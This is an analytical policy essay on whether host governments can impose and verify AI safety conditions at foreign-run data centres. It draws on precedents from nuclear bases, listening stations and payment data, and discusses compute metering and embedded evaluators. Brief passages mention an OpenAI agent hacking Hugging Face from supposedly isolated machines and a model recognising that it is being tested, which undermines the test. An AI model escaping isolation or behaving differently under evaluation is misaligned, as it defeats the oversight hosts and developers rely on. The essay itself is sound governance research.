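A government can enforce a refusal more easily at a data centre than at a base. Trump's remark that American forces could simply fly in to Spain was a boast, but a base has foreign troops on it, whereas a data centre has technicians, many of them locals, whose employer must obey the local courts. If the UAE banned a particular model from Stargate UAE, OpenAI could not resist the ban by force.

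But the ban might achieve less than refusing the use of a military base. A runway near Iraq or Afghanistan is valuable because of where it is, and the American division that couldn't cross Turkey spent weeks at sea. If OpenAI had spare capacity elsewhere, it could reroute requests almost at once, and the ban wouldn't change the model itself.

Data centres also differ from bases in timing. Spain had leverage in 1988 because its agreement was expiring while the F-16s were already at Torrejón and the United States had no replacement base ready. The equivalent date for a data centre is when the chips wear out, and by then the host has lost most of its leverage. A contract that came up for renewal a year or two after the chips arrived would suit the host much better, but a careful developer would refuse to sign one.

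Unlike the US government, OpenAI can't suspend a defence treaty or threaten an embargo, and it may care less about looking weak. If handing over an incident report would hurt it less than a delay, it has good reason to comply. The host can also turn to another developer, whereas the Philippines had no second superpower that it wanted at Subic. But other developers have the same reasons to fear setting a precedent, and they might all refuse the host's demands.

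Washington could respond to a safety rule by delaying chip licences, which the UAE needs far more than Spain needs American trade. The EU also negotiates trade for Spain, and no similar bloc negotiates chip licences for the Gulf states. But Washington might not object to a rule that only required OpenAI to report accidents. It punished New Zealand over a policy that affected American nuclear forces, but accepted the removal of its F-16s from Spain.

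Public opinion would probably push hosts to demand things other than AI safety. Foreign troops bring noise, crime and the risk of being dragged into a war, and a majority of Spaniards backed their government's refusal in 2026. Complaints about data centres concern electricity prices and water. A government that cut the power to one over a missing safety test would have trouble explaining why, unless an AI system had recently done something alarming. A bad accident could increase public support for safety demands, as the Iran war did for Spain's refusal.

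### What would settle the question for compute

The most useful evidence would come from a host that set a condition on what could run on its soil. Suppose the UAE required every model at Stargate UAE to pass a published test for helping with cyberattacks. If OpenAI ran the test and fixed the model for all its users, the UAE's condition would have influenced safety practice in other countries too. If OpenAI kept an older model in Abu Dhabi and released the new one everywhere else, the UAE would have got what New Zealand got, a limit that applied only on its own territory. Researchers could tell which had happened by comparing which models were available in each country and when they were released.

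They would also need to know whether the rule was adopted before or after the chips were installed. If hold-up works for compute as it did for the F-16s, hosts should win better terms after installation than when they signed the contract. Chip replacement, probably around 2030 for the earliest chips at Stargate UAE, would then test whether those gains last. If they disappeared with the old chips, that would suggest the host's leverage had been temporary.

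Washington's reaction would be informative even if the developer agreed to the host's request. If the Commerce Department delayed a chip licence after a host passed a safety rule, later hosts would notice, and fewer safety requests from them could mean that the punishment had worked. Hegseth's review should decide whether the destroyers stay at Rota, so it may give an early hint of how far American retaliation goes. The hint would be weak, because the new Spanish government may offer the access that the old one refused.

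Failed requests are the hardest to find evidence of. Kyrgyzstan's request to try an American airman became public because a man had died. A host that asked OpenAI for an audit right during contract talks, and gave up when OpenAI objected, would probably never mention it. Negotiators' accounts or early drafts of the hosting contracts could show whether hosts have asked for safety terms and been refused, or have never asked.

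## Can a host find out what is done on its soil? Evidence from nuclear arms, listening stations and payment data

A host that won a safety commitment would then need to find out whether the developer was keeping it. Host governments have faced this problem for more than seventy years, mostly with American nuclear weapons and listening stations. Archives and leaks have since shown how well some of their agreements worked.

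Suppose OpenAI promised never to run a model at Stargate UAE that had failed a safety test on helping with cyberattacks. If the UAE had a consultation right, OpenAI would have to ask its opinion before running such a model. If it had a veto, the model couldn't start until the UAE agreed. If it had an audit right, Emirati inspectors could read the test results.

Of consultation, a veto and an audit right, consultation is the weakest because it relies on the developer to raise the matter, and a government can't easily notice when it hasn't been consulted. A veto requires less trust in the developer, especially if the machine physically won't run without the host. An audit right doesn't let the host stop anything, but it helps the host learn when to use its other powers.

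### Britain's "joint decision"

In 1950 the US Air Force was sending bombers and the casings of atomic bombs to Britain. That November, with Chinese troops fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman told reporters that using the bomb there had always been under consideration. Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington, and Truman assured him that he wouldn't consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman declined, saying that if a man's word was no good, "it wasn't made any better by writing it down", according to the US State Department record.

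*Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, shows that Truman and his advisers soon tried to withdraw even the spoken promise. The public statement after the visit said only that the United States intended to keep Britain "informed".

Britain did better over the bases on its own soil. In October 1951 the two governments agreed that using them in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in the light of "the circumstances prevailing at the time". The prime minister later told the Commons that no formal document recorded the understanding (Hansard, 1957). Truman and Winston Churchill repeated the wording in a public communiqué in January 1952.

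The phrase about circumstances was an escape clause. A president who believed that Soviet missiles were on their way might have only minutes to decide, and Washington never agreed to a British veto, even over weapons kept in Britain. In 1958 two officials, Robert Murphy and Patrick Dean, worked out the procedure. If there was time, the president and the prime minister would hold a conference call. If radar showed an imminent attack, commanders could send the bombers off at once, but the crews would not fly past a set line without definite orders to continue. This gave the two leaders a little longer to talk.

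Later British governments asked for the understanding to be reconfirmed whenever either country changed its leader, and for new wording as the weapons changed. Presidents usually agreed to small changes and resisted large ones. In 1960 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted the two countries to decide jointly before an American submarine fired any missile within 100 miles of Britain. President Dwight Eisenhower promised to seek consent only for launches inside British territorial waters, and the promise stayed secret because the Pentagon objected.

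American officials wanted secrecy partly because they feared "whetting the appetite of other NATO countries". An AI developer would have the same motive to hide any inspection rights it gave one host, and the secrecy would make it harder for other hosts to ask for the same rights.

Canada's experience shows how such an understanding could fail. US officials had told Canadian diplomats that they would treat them much as they treated the British. In July 1965 Canadian officials learned that the US Air Force had moved nuclear weapons for its interceptors to Goose Bay in Labrador, after telling them that it had no immediate plans to do so. By then they also knew that the president had authorised commanders to use some weapons in an emergency without consulting anyone, including him and the Canadian prime minister. The two governments agreed on procedures that September, and Canada accepted much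 the same emergency authority.

No nuclear emergency has tested the British understanding. It also covers conventional weapons, as a prime minister confirmed in Hansard's *United States Bases, United Kingdom*, and it has had some effect on their use. In 1986 Ronald Reagan asked Margaret Thatcher for permission to bomb Libya with aircraft based in England, and she questioned him about the targets before agreeing. Starmer's limited permission for strikes on Iran in 2026 probably rests on the same understanding. In both cases Washington had time to ask, and it could hardly have hidden dozens of aircraft taking off from English airfields.

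### Thor's two keys

Britain had a much stronger right over Thor, an American nuclear missile with a range of 1,500 miles. Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 of the missiles from sites in eastern England, while American officers kept custody of the warheads.

Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, used archives and the memories of former launch officers to describe how the controls worked. Launch orders came through separate British and American chains of command. A British officer turned a key that started the launch sequence, and an American officer turned another that armed the warhead. If the British government refused, its officer would not turn the key and the missile would not launch.

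The United States gave Britain this veto over Thor after refusing one over the bombers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Eisenhower administration urgently wanted missiles within range of Soviet territory, and it had no other place ready for sixty of them. British crews were also going to operate the missiles, so the Americans gave up less by sharing control than they would have with bombers flown by their own pilots.

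British ministers were under attack from the Labour opposition and anti-nuclear protesters, and they asked only for a clause that "would at least appear" to give Britain some physical control. They got more than the appearance of control.

The two-key system on the Thor missiles wasn't perfect. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then changed all the missiles. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed a missile without American consent, because the Americans never fitted Thor with permissive action links, the coded locks they put on other nuclear weapons. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, since only one American took part in each launch.

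The need for speed also weakened the arrangement. With the warheads in a central store, crews would need up to 57 hours to get a missile ready, but British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. American law required exclusive American custody of the warheads, and a memo to the secretary of state pointed out that this now amounted to holding one of two keys. Britain held the other key and could claim exclusive custody just as well.

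The veto did not cover weapons based elsewhere. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Britain could have blocked the launch of the sixty Thor missiles on its soil, but not of American bombers and missiles in other countries. Twigge and Scott found that the Thors had almost no political importance in the crisis, although Macmillan was inclined to offer them in a bargain.

A comparable arrangement for a data centre would give the host one of the two codes needed to start a model there. The UAE could then keep an untested model from running in Abu Dhabi without first having to find out that it was running there, but OpenAI could still run the model in Texas.

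### Japan's unasked question

The arrangements that accompanied the 1960 security treaty between Japan and the United States gave Japan a right to be consulted before the Americans introduced nuclear weapons. The Japanese public took this to mean that no such weapon would arrive unless Washington asked first. Washington took "introduction" to mean placing or installing weapons on Japanese territory, and considered a ship that called at a Japanese port with nuclear weapons on board to be only in transit.

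A confidential record of discussion from January 1960 set out the American reading of the rule on introducing nuclear weapons into Japan. In April 1963 the US ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, met the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, and found that he had no Japanese copy of the record. Reischauer went through the English text with him, according to Wampler (2009), who collected the American documents for the National Security Archive. Ohira accepted that the rule didn't apply to weapons aboard ships passing through Japanese waters.

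Japanese governments kept telling parliament that port calls by nuclear-armed ships required consultation, and that no nuclear weapons could have entered because the United States had never consulted Japan. This reasoning was sound only if both governments meant the same thing by "introduction", and after 1963 the foreign ministry knew that they didn't. American officials refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons.

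In 1972 the US Navy wanted to base an aircraft carrier at Yokosuka, near Tokyo. Acting Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson worried that a public debate would force Japan to ask for consultation. He wrote that Washington had long preferred to avoid consultation and that Japan's government, "anxious to avoid responsibility for our actions", had agreed. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird rejected basing the carriers there without nuclear weapons, saying it would weaken deterrence and set a bad precedent.

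The arrangement became public gradually. Reischauer described it to the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* in 1981, and American archives released documents that mentioned it, but the Liberal Democratic Party, which governed Japan for most of the period, kept denying it. After the party lost the 2009 election, the new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an investigation on taking office, according to a transcript from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

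The investigating panel reported in March 2010, 47 years after Reischauer's meeting with Ohira. According to Tanaka (2010), in *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift*, it confirmed a "tacit agreement" on port calls and said that governments had given "dishonest explanations, including lies". It also found that many key documents were missing. By then the dispute had little practical importance, because American surface ships had stopped carrying nuclear weapons after 1991.

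Japan could have insisted on its reading of the treaty, but New Zealand did something similar in 1985 and lost its American defence guarantee. Japan, facing the Soviet Union and China, had far more to lose. Even in 2010, Klingner warned in *Politics of Well-Known Japanese “Secrets” Risk American Nuclear Umbrella* that Japan's new government was risking American protection by exploiting the affair politically.

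Denmark made a similar choice over Greenland. From 1957 its public policy banned nuclear weapons from Danish territory in peacetime. That November the Americans asked Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether he wanted to know if they were going to store such weapons in Greenland, and he answered in a secret letter that their remarks called for no comment from him. The Americans took this as permission and kept nuclear weapons at their base at Thule from 1958 until 1965. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near the base. The crash exposed the nuclear-armed flights, but Danes did not learn of the letter until 1995.

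In both countries the host government had a right and chose not to use it. A better-worded consultation clause wouldn't have helped much, because the leaders who would have received the answer didn't want it.

### Australians inside the site

Australia took a different approach and put its own people inside the stations. Its first difficulty was with North West Cape, a station on the western coast that the US Navy had run under a 1963 agreement. The station sent messages to submarines, including those carrying nuclear missiles. The Labor Party had wanted a say over individual orders sent through it, and Gough Whitlam told parliament there should be "no annihilation without representation", according to The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013).

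In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States put its forces worldwide on a higher state of alert. The station passed the alert on, and the Australian government learned of it afterwards. According to an American policy paper in the Ford Library, Whitlam, then prime minister, publicly questioned whether the alert was necessary.

In January 1974 his defence minister, Lance Barnard, went to Washington to renegotiate. An Australian would become deputy commander, and 35 Australian servicemen would take key posts covering every part of the station's operations, according to Papers Past's *Aust. control at Cape*, a wire report from the time. The station also became a joint facility, and the Americans gave up some of their exclusive rights to the land, according to PM Transcripts' *Amendment of the North West Cape Agreement* (1974).

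Australia didn't get control over the messages. An Australian officer could see that the transmitters were busy, but would have needed American codes to read an order to a submarine. Senior Labor figures were still asking for joint control in the early 1980s.

Prime Minister Bob Hawke's government then settled for approving a site's general purpose instead of controlling what it did each day. In the Strategist article, the defence analyst Rod Lyon credits Hawke with persuading Labor to accept this. The policy is called "full knowledge and concurrence", and it applies above all to Pine Gap, a station near Alice Springs that controls American spy satellites and receives their data.

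Pyne (2019), a former defence minister, explained Australia's policy of "full knowledge and concurrence" to parliament in *Ministerial Statement*. "Full knowledge" means that Australia understands in detail every capability and activity on its soil. "Concurrence" means that it approves the presence and purpose of a capability, but not each task. The United States must consult Australia about a new purpose or a significant change to an old one, report on results, and describe new equipment early enough for Australia to check that it fits the agreed purposes. Australia can withdraw its agreement.

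The government's claim to know what is done at Pine Gap is believable because of the Australians who work there. According to Hawke's 1988 *Parliamentary Statement by the Prime Minister on the Joint Defence Facilities*, only a handful of Australian government employees had done the central work at Pine Gap in the 1970s and early 1980s. The plan was to raise their share to about 30% within two or three years and to make an Australian deputy chief. Hawke said this integration was why the government could be sure it knew about all aspects of the operations.

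Some of Pine Gap's most persistent critics agree that Australia knows what goes on there. *Australia's participation in the Pine Gap enterprise* (Ball, Robinson and Tanter, 2016) found that Australians could enter every area except the American cryptographic room, where the United States handles its own codes. Every team of interest in the operations room had an Australian member. Australian officials thought they had a much more equal arrangement than Britain had at Menwith Hill, the companion station in Yorkshire.

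Total staff numbers can overstate how much a host learns. Pyne said about half of Pine Gap's workforce was Australian. Ball and colleagues counted about 420 Australians there in June 2008, but some 320 worked for contractors, 50 were police officers, and only about 50 were government employees in operations. Some contractors may also have had technical jobs, but Canberra probably learned more from the 50 in operations than it could have from several hundred cooks, guards and builders.

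Critics mostly dispute how much Australia can do with what it knows. Ball and colleagues found that the great majority of the satellites' tasks came from the United States and reflected its priorities. Australia had approved intelligence gathering as a purpose, so it had no separate decision to make when the United States pointed the satellites at a new country.

The 2026 war with Iran gave this legal point practical importance. Richard Tanter, one of the three researchers on the 2016 study, argued in *Australia’s six pathways to the war with Iran* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) that Pine Gap was helping the United States and Israel to find targets and detect missile launches. His evidence was indirect and included the area that the satellites cover and a 2024 job advertisement for a Farsi speaker to work from Alice Springs. The claim is still plausible, since warning of missile launches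 is one of the site's acknowledged purposes.

After the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese avoided direct questions about Pine Gap, according to Smith's *Australia deserves more than a deafening silence*. The government doesn't comment on intelligence, so Australians couldn't learn whether their officials had objected, or even whether they had asked. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament and former intelligence officer, has demanded that parliament be able to scrutinise any Australian part in the strikes on Iran (SBS's *Is Australia providing intelligence for the US-Israel attacks on Iran?*).

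Another objection rests on one word in a secret document that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked. Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026) quotes the document as saying that Pine Gap will operate only with Australia's "Full Knowledge and Compliance", and treats the use of "compliance" instead of "concurrence", the word in the official slogan, as significant. It may be, but an official could also have misremembered the slogan, and the observed division of tasks is better evidence of who decides.

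Australia also accepted a longer commitment in return for its places inside the stations. Until 1988 either government could end the agreements on Pine Gap and its sister station at Nurrungar with one year's notice. The new arrangements extended them for ten years and required three years' notice after that. Hawke wanted this stability and saw the sites as important for arms control. But a government that discovered something unacceptable would now have to tolerate it for much longer or break the agreement.

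If the Australian model were applied to AI, the host's engineers would work in the operator's team at the data centre and might learn a lot about the jobs running there. The developer could still keep its own equivalent of the cryptographic room, and would probably want to.

### European payments in American hands

The payment-data case began with the United States as the host. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, including the names of payer and payee and the amount. It kept copies in two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. To trace terrorists' money after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records from Virginia. A payment from Paris to Madrid could therefore leave a record that American officials could search.

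Europeans found out when *The New York Times* reported the programme in June 2006. The Belgian privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law. Washington promised to use the data only against terrorism, and in 2008 the EU sent a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to check that it was keeping its promise. He reported favourably, but he had no power to stop a search.

SWIFT then built a new centre in Switzerland. From the end of 2009 it stored messages sent within Europe only at its European sites, so the Treasury could no longer get them with an order served in Virginia and needed European consent. On 30 November 2009, EU governments signed an interim deal to keep the data flowing. The next day, the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the power to reject such agreements.

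Parliament used the power on 11 February 2010, when it rejected the deal by 378 votes to 196. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had telephoned Parliament's president to argue for the deal, and the Treasury had warned of a gap in security. Five months later, Parliament approved a new agreement by 484 votes to 109.

The new deal had checks that the old one lacked. Europol, the EU's police agency, would have to verify that each American request for data was necessary and as narrow as possible. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, would watch the searches in Washington and could block any that lacked a link to terrorism. The two sides would also review the arrangement together.

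In November 2010, a few months after Europol began checking American requests for payment data, its data-protection supervisors inspected the checks. They found that the written requests were nearly identical and too vague for Europol to judge properly, yet Europol had approved them all. American officials had explained some of the requests orally, on condition that nobody take notes, so the inspectors couldn't check what Europol had relied on. Europol could also ask the US Treasury for leads from the same data, which gave it a reason to want the transfers to continue.

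The overseers in Washington seem to have done better. According to the joint reviews, they questioned some searches, usually because the terms were too broad, and stopped a small number. The low number could mean that the analysts had learned the rules or that the overseers were lenient, and outsiders can't tell which. Still, the overseers watched the searches take place and had the authority to halt them, which is more than any of the consultation agreements provided.

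Even the inspectors' work depended on American consent. When a member of the European Parliament asked for a report by Europol's supervisors, Europol refused to release it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, then tried to read it. The United States withheld permission, and the Ombudsman closed the inquiry in 2014 without seeing the report.

The audit also covered only the route that the agreement described. In September 2013, news organisations reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had targeted SWIFT's network directly. Parliament had the power to block the agreement before it took effect, but its later vote of 280 to 254 to call for suspension had no legal force. The Commission said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in place.

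The payment data case is probably the best precedent for a host that wants audit rights from an AI developer. The Americans accepted the checks because the records had left their territory and a parliament had shown that it would refuse. But payment messages have a fixed format, and an overseer can understand a search for a person's name fairly quickly. A developer's safety testing is far less uniform and would take much more expertise to judge.

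### Denmark's inquiry into its own cables

Denmark had even better access than the EU. Several international fibre-optic cables pass through the country, and from the late 1990s its military intelligence service, FE, worked with the NSA to tap them. FE owned the connection and stored the data at a site near Copenhagen. The two agencies searched the data with an American program, XKeyscore. Formally, the NSA was not allowed to use the system against Danish citizens or companies.

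After Snowden's leaks in 2013, some at FE wondered whether the NSA was keeping its word. FE set up a secret group of four hackers and analysts, who examined the telephone numbers and other search terms that the NSA had entered. According to the Danish broadcaster DR, the group reported to FE's leaders in May 2015 that the NSA had used the system to spy on politicians in Germany, including Chancellor Angela Merkel, and in France, Sweden and Norway. DR also reported that the NSA had searched for information on Danish ministries and a Danish defence company.

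The inquiry succeeded because FE held the records and employed people who could read them, but more than 15 years passed before anyone looked. The filters FE had installed to protect Danes would not have protected a German chancellor, since the promise didn't cover her.

FE's leaders received the report, but the public was not told about it. An employee eventually took material to the independent board that oversees the Danish intelligence services. In August 2020 the board accused FE of withholding information from it and of possibly passing on data about Danes unlawfully. The government suspended FE's chief, Lars Findsen. A commission of inquiry concluded in December 2021 that there was no basis for the criticism of FE, but it kept nearly all of its reasoning secret. The commission did not publicly establish what the NSA had done, so the fullest account is still DR's, which relies on unnamed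 sources.

The Danish government never announced any penalty for the NSA. Denmark valued the partnership because it gave a small country access to American intelligence, which it would have lost by cutting the connection. FE could find out what the NSA was doing, but its leaders had reasons not to disclose it.

### Knowing and acting

| Host | Strongest right | Could the host notice a breach? | What it could do next |
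|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, bombers | Consultation | Perhaps only when the aircraft took off | Protest, or close the bases later |
| Britain, Thor | Physical veto | It didn't need to | Leave the key alone |
| Japan, port calls | Consultation | No, unless the Americans confirmed it | Refuse ships |
| Australia, Pine Gap | Staff inside | Probably, outside the cryptographic room | Withdraw, with long notice |
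| EU, payment data | Audit, with power to block a search | Yes, within the agreed searches | Block a search or end the agreement |
| Denmark, cables | Control of the data | Yes, after a special inquiry | Cut the connection |

The rights that worked best gave the host's own people a key, a search screen or a list of telephone numbers, so they could see or stop an activity without relying on the partner's reports. The EU's checks were weakest at Europol, which had to judge American requests from the Americans' own descriptions of them.

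Access was less useful when the people who had it couldn't tell anyone with power. Australian staff at Pine Gap can tell ministers but not the public, so voters can't judge whether ministers act on what they know. In Denmark, the information didn't get past the agency's leaders until someone bypassed them. A host that wanted the right to audit AI would have to decide in advance who would receive the findings, and would be wise to choose a body outside the ministry that secured the data centre.

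A parliament can be that body if it can refuse. The European Parliament got better terms because its consent was necessary, while Japan's parliament approved a treaty whose real meaning the government concealed. The UAE's Federal National Council is mainly advisory, so any bad news about Stargate UAE would go to the rulers who approved it. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national-security adviser, also controls G42, which would give him commercial reasons to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

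Parliaments also lose influence once they have approved an agreement. A host could keep some influence by making the agreement expire every two years, so that the developer had to ask for renewal. Britain did a milder version of this by seeking a new assurance from each US president. Australia moved in the opposite direction in 1988. A developer that had spent billions of dollars on a site would resist a two-year term.

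Delays in discovery matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Japan's policy on port calls lasted for decades, so a disclosure after ten years would still have come in time to change it. AI developers replace their leading models within months. If the UAE learned in 2036 that OpenAI had skipped a test in 2027, the model would have been retired long before, and any harm would already have been done. Archives and whistleblowers exposed most of these cases, but they can't be relied on to reveal a problem within months. To find out in time, a host would need people or instruments in place while the model was running.

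## What a data centre can and cannot reveal about AI safety practice

Installing instruments is easier than stationing people. At Stargate UAE, the local utility can meter the electricity, customs officers can count the chips as they arrive, and the police can check the fence. Outsiders such as Epoch AI have satellite photographs.

The operator sees much more, including which customer is using which chips, for how many hours, and how much data the machines send to each other and to the internet. Only the developer has the training records and test results and knows what its staff argued about before a release. The developer also controls the weights. Because OpenAI helps to operate Stargate UAE, Oracle is the only company running the site that could report on OpenAI without reporting on itself.

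| Safety practice | Who can see it | What the host would need |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, fences and entry checks | Host, builder, operator | A right of entry |
| Protecting weights from theft | Developer, operator in part | A security audit of the computers as well as the building |
| Declaring large training runs | Developer, operator | The operator's records of chip-hours, with power use as a rough check |
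| Knowing who the customers are | Operator | A law requiring identity checks and records |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Developer | Test results, or a chip that can prove which test ran |
| Monitoring models in use | Developer | The monitoring logs and someone who can interpret them |
| Reporting incidents | Developer; the operator may notice odd traffic | A reporting duty and access to staff |
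| Deciding on release | Developer | Internal documents and interviews |

A host can check the guards and the rough scale of the computing by itself, and it can learn about customers and large jobs by passing a law that binds the operator. It needs the developer's cooperation to learn about testing, monitoring and release decisions, which make up most of safety practice.

Incidents are a partial exception. When the OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, machines that were supposed to be isolated must have exchanged data with an outside website. An operator might have noticed the traffic, but it probably couldn't have read it, and it would have needed to know that the machines were meant to be isolated to recognise a problem.

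### From megawatts to operations

Suppose a host knows only that a data centre drew 100 megawatts for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the site could run about 71,000 of them. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so this estimate assumes they average 35% of full speed.

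71,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

The site would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in under five days. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total the site would reach in about 46 days.

The assumptions are rough, but the conclusion holds under most changes to them. At 20% of full speed the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and at 50% it would be 2.8 × 10²⁶, so the site passes both thresholds either way. The type of chip matters more. Epoch AI expects the finished gigawatt at Stargate UAE to match the computing power of two million H100s, while this method gives only about 714,000, because newer chips do more computation per kilowatt. A host can correct for that if it knows which chips came through customs.

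So the host learns how much computing the site could have done, but not what it was for. The chips could have spent all 90 days answering ChatGPT users, or trained thirty models at about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations each, all below the EU's threshold. A developer could also hide a large run by splitting it between Abu Dhabi and Texas, so that neither site seemed to have done enough computing for it.

The pattern of power use can suggest that a data centre is training AI, since training tends to draw steady power for weeks while demand from users rises and falls over the day. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a power meter alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often it would raise a false alarm. Small runs are even harder to spot. Training the language model BLOOM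 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is too little to notice on a 100-megawatt site.

The number of operations is also a poor measure of danger. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. Two developers could also use the same 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train similar models, with much the same electricity bill, even if one then tested its model for months and the other released it untested.

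### What an operator could report

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use operators much as they already use banks and airlines. Banks must identify their customers and act against illicit payments, and airlines must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding. Operators would protect models and data from theft, record who used how much computing, verify that customers were doing what they had declared, and cut off those who broke the rules.

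They considered this feasible mainly because operators already collect much of the information for billing and for running their machines. These records are enough to estimate how much computing a job used, and probably to tell training from inference, without reading the customer's code. But an operator can't currently find out whether a customer ran a particular safety test, or what data the customer trained on, without direct access to the customer's code and data. A host that wants to know about tests would therefore learn little from the operator's ordinary records.

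Even telling AI training from other work is hard. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the customers weren't trying to disguise their jobs, and researchers haven't systematically tested such software against customers who do. Suppose 20 of an operator's 1,000 jobs are AI training. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would flag 19 of those 20, along with 49 of the other 980. If the aim were only to find frontier training, screening jobs by chip-hours first would remove most of the false alarms, because frontier training runs are so large.

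The United States began to build part of this system and then stopped. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for developers to report large training runs, and for operators to report big clusters and check the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order's reporting threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second. The 71,000 chips in the worked example have a combined top speed of about 7 × 10¹⁹, so their operator would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

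The operator's roles in verification and enforcement seem to have remained mostly proposals. The EU places its duties on developers, who calculate their own training compute, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. Washington's November 2026 restriction on Chinese companies' remote use of chips pushes operators abroad to find out who their customers are. But an operator can keep Chinese companies out without learning anything about how an American developer tests its models.

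Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would need many countries to adopt it, because developers could otherwise move work to places with weaker oversight. This problem is worst for a host acting alone. If the UAE made Oracle report every training run in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI could train in Texas and use Abu Dhabi only to serve users. Washington could also order Oracle, as an American company, to withhold the records. Still, a host that got the records would know how much of the site's capacity went to training, which it couldn't learn from the electricity meter.

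### Meters inside the chips

A host that doesn't trust the operator might prefer a record the operator can't alter, which the chip itself could keep. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory use and network traffic. But Nvidia designed those counters for finding faults, and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

Researchers have proposed sturdier designs. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Another seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which monitors every instruction and all the data going in and out.

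None of these designs was ready in April 2026, when Ansari rated twenty hardware-level methods of governing AI. Operators could already use billing records and coarse power monitoring, and classify the jobs of cooperative customers. Identity checks needed some more engineering and coordination. On-chip metering still needed research and had no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years before enough chips have them. Counting from April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. The first chips at Stargate UAE will probably need replacing around 2030, so meters would come too late for them and perhaps for their replacements.

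The host would also need to know who controls the meter. In several designs the chip runs only with a valid signed licence, and Nvidia and the US government are better placed to sign it than the UAE. Unless the UAE had its own signature, as Britain had its own key for Thor missiles, the meter would mainly let Washington shut down chips in Abu Dhabi.

Even a perfect meter would only count operations. To check a safety test, the host would need something closer to confidential computing, in which a chip runs a job in a sealed part of the machine and can produce a signed record of which program ran. Heim and colleagues think that, with more research, a customer could use this to prove details of its work without revealing its code or data. The UAE could then demand proof that OpenAI had run an agreed cyberattack test on the exact model it was about to load in Abu Dhabi. That proof would be only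 as informative as the test itself, which is less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested.

A host might find it easier to get a role in designing such tools than a right to read the results. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged verification research to be one of the areas better suited to cooperation, even between the United States and China. They were warier of jointly testing whether AI models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because the tests involve national-security secrets. One precedent they cite for cooperation between rivals is the coded lock for nuclear weapons, whose basic design the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An ally with good engineers should be an easier partner than the Soviet Union was.

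### Evaluators inside the developer

People can find out things that instruments can't, but for most safety practice they need to be in the developer's office. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its public release, often long after the company had begun using it internally. Tests of the model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every copy of it, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues that pre-release testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A host that runs only inference is in much the same position as those testers.

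Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can publicly criticise the removals.

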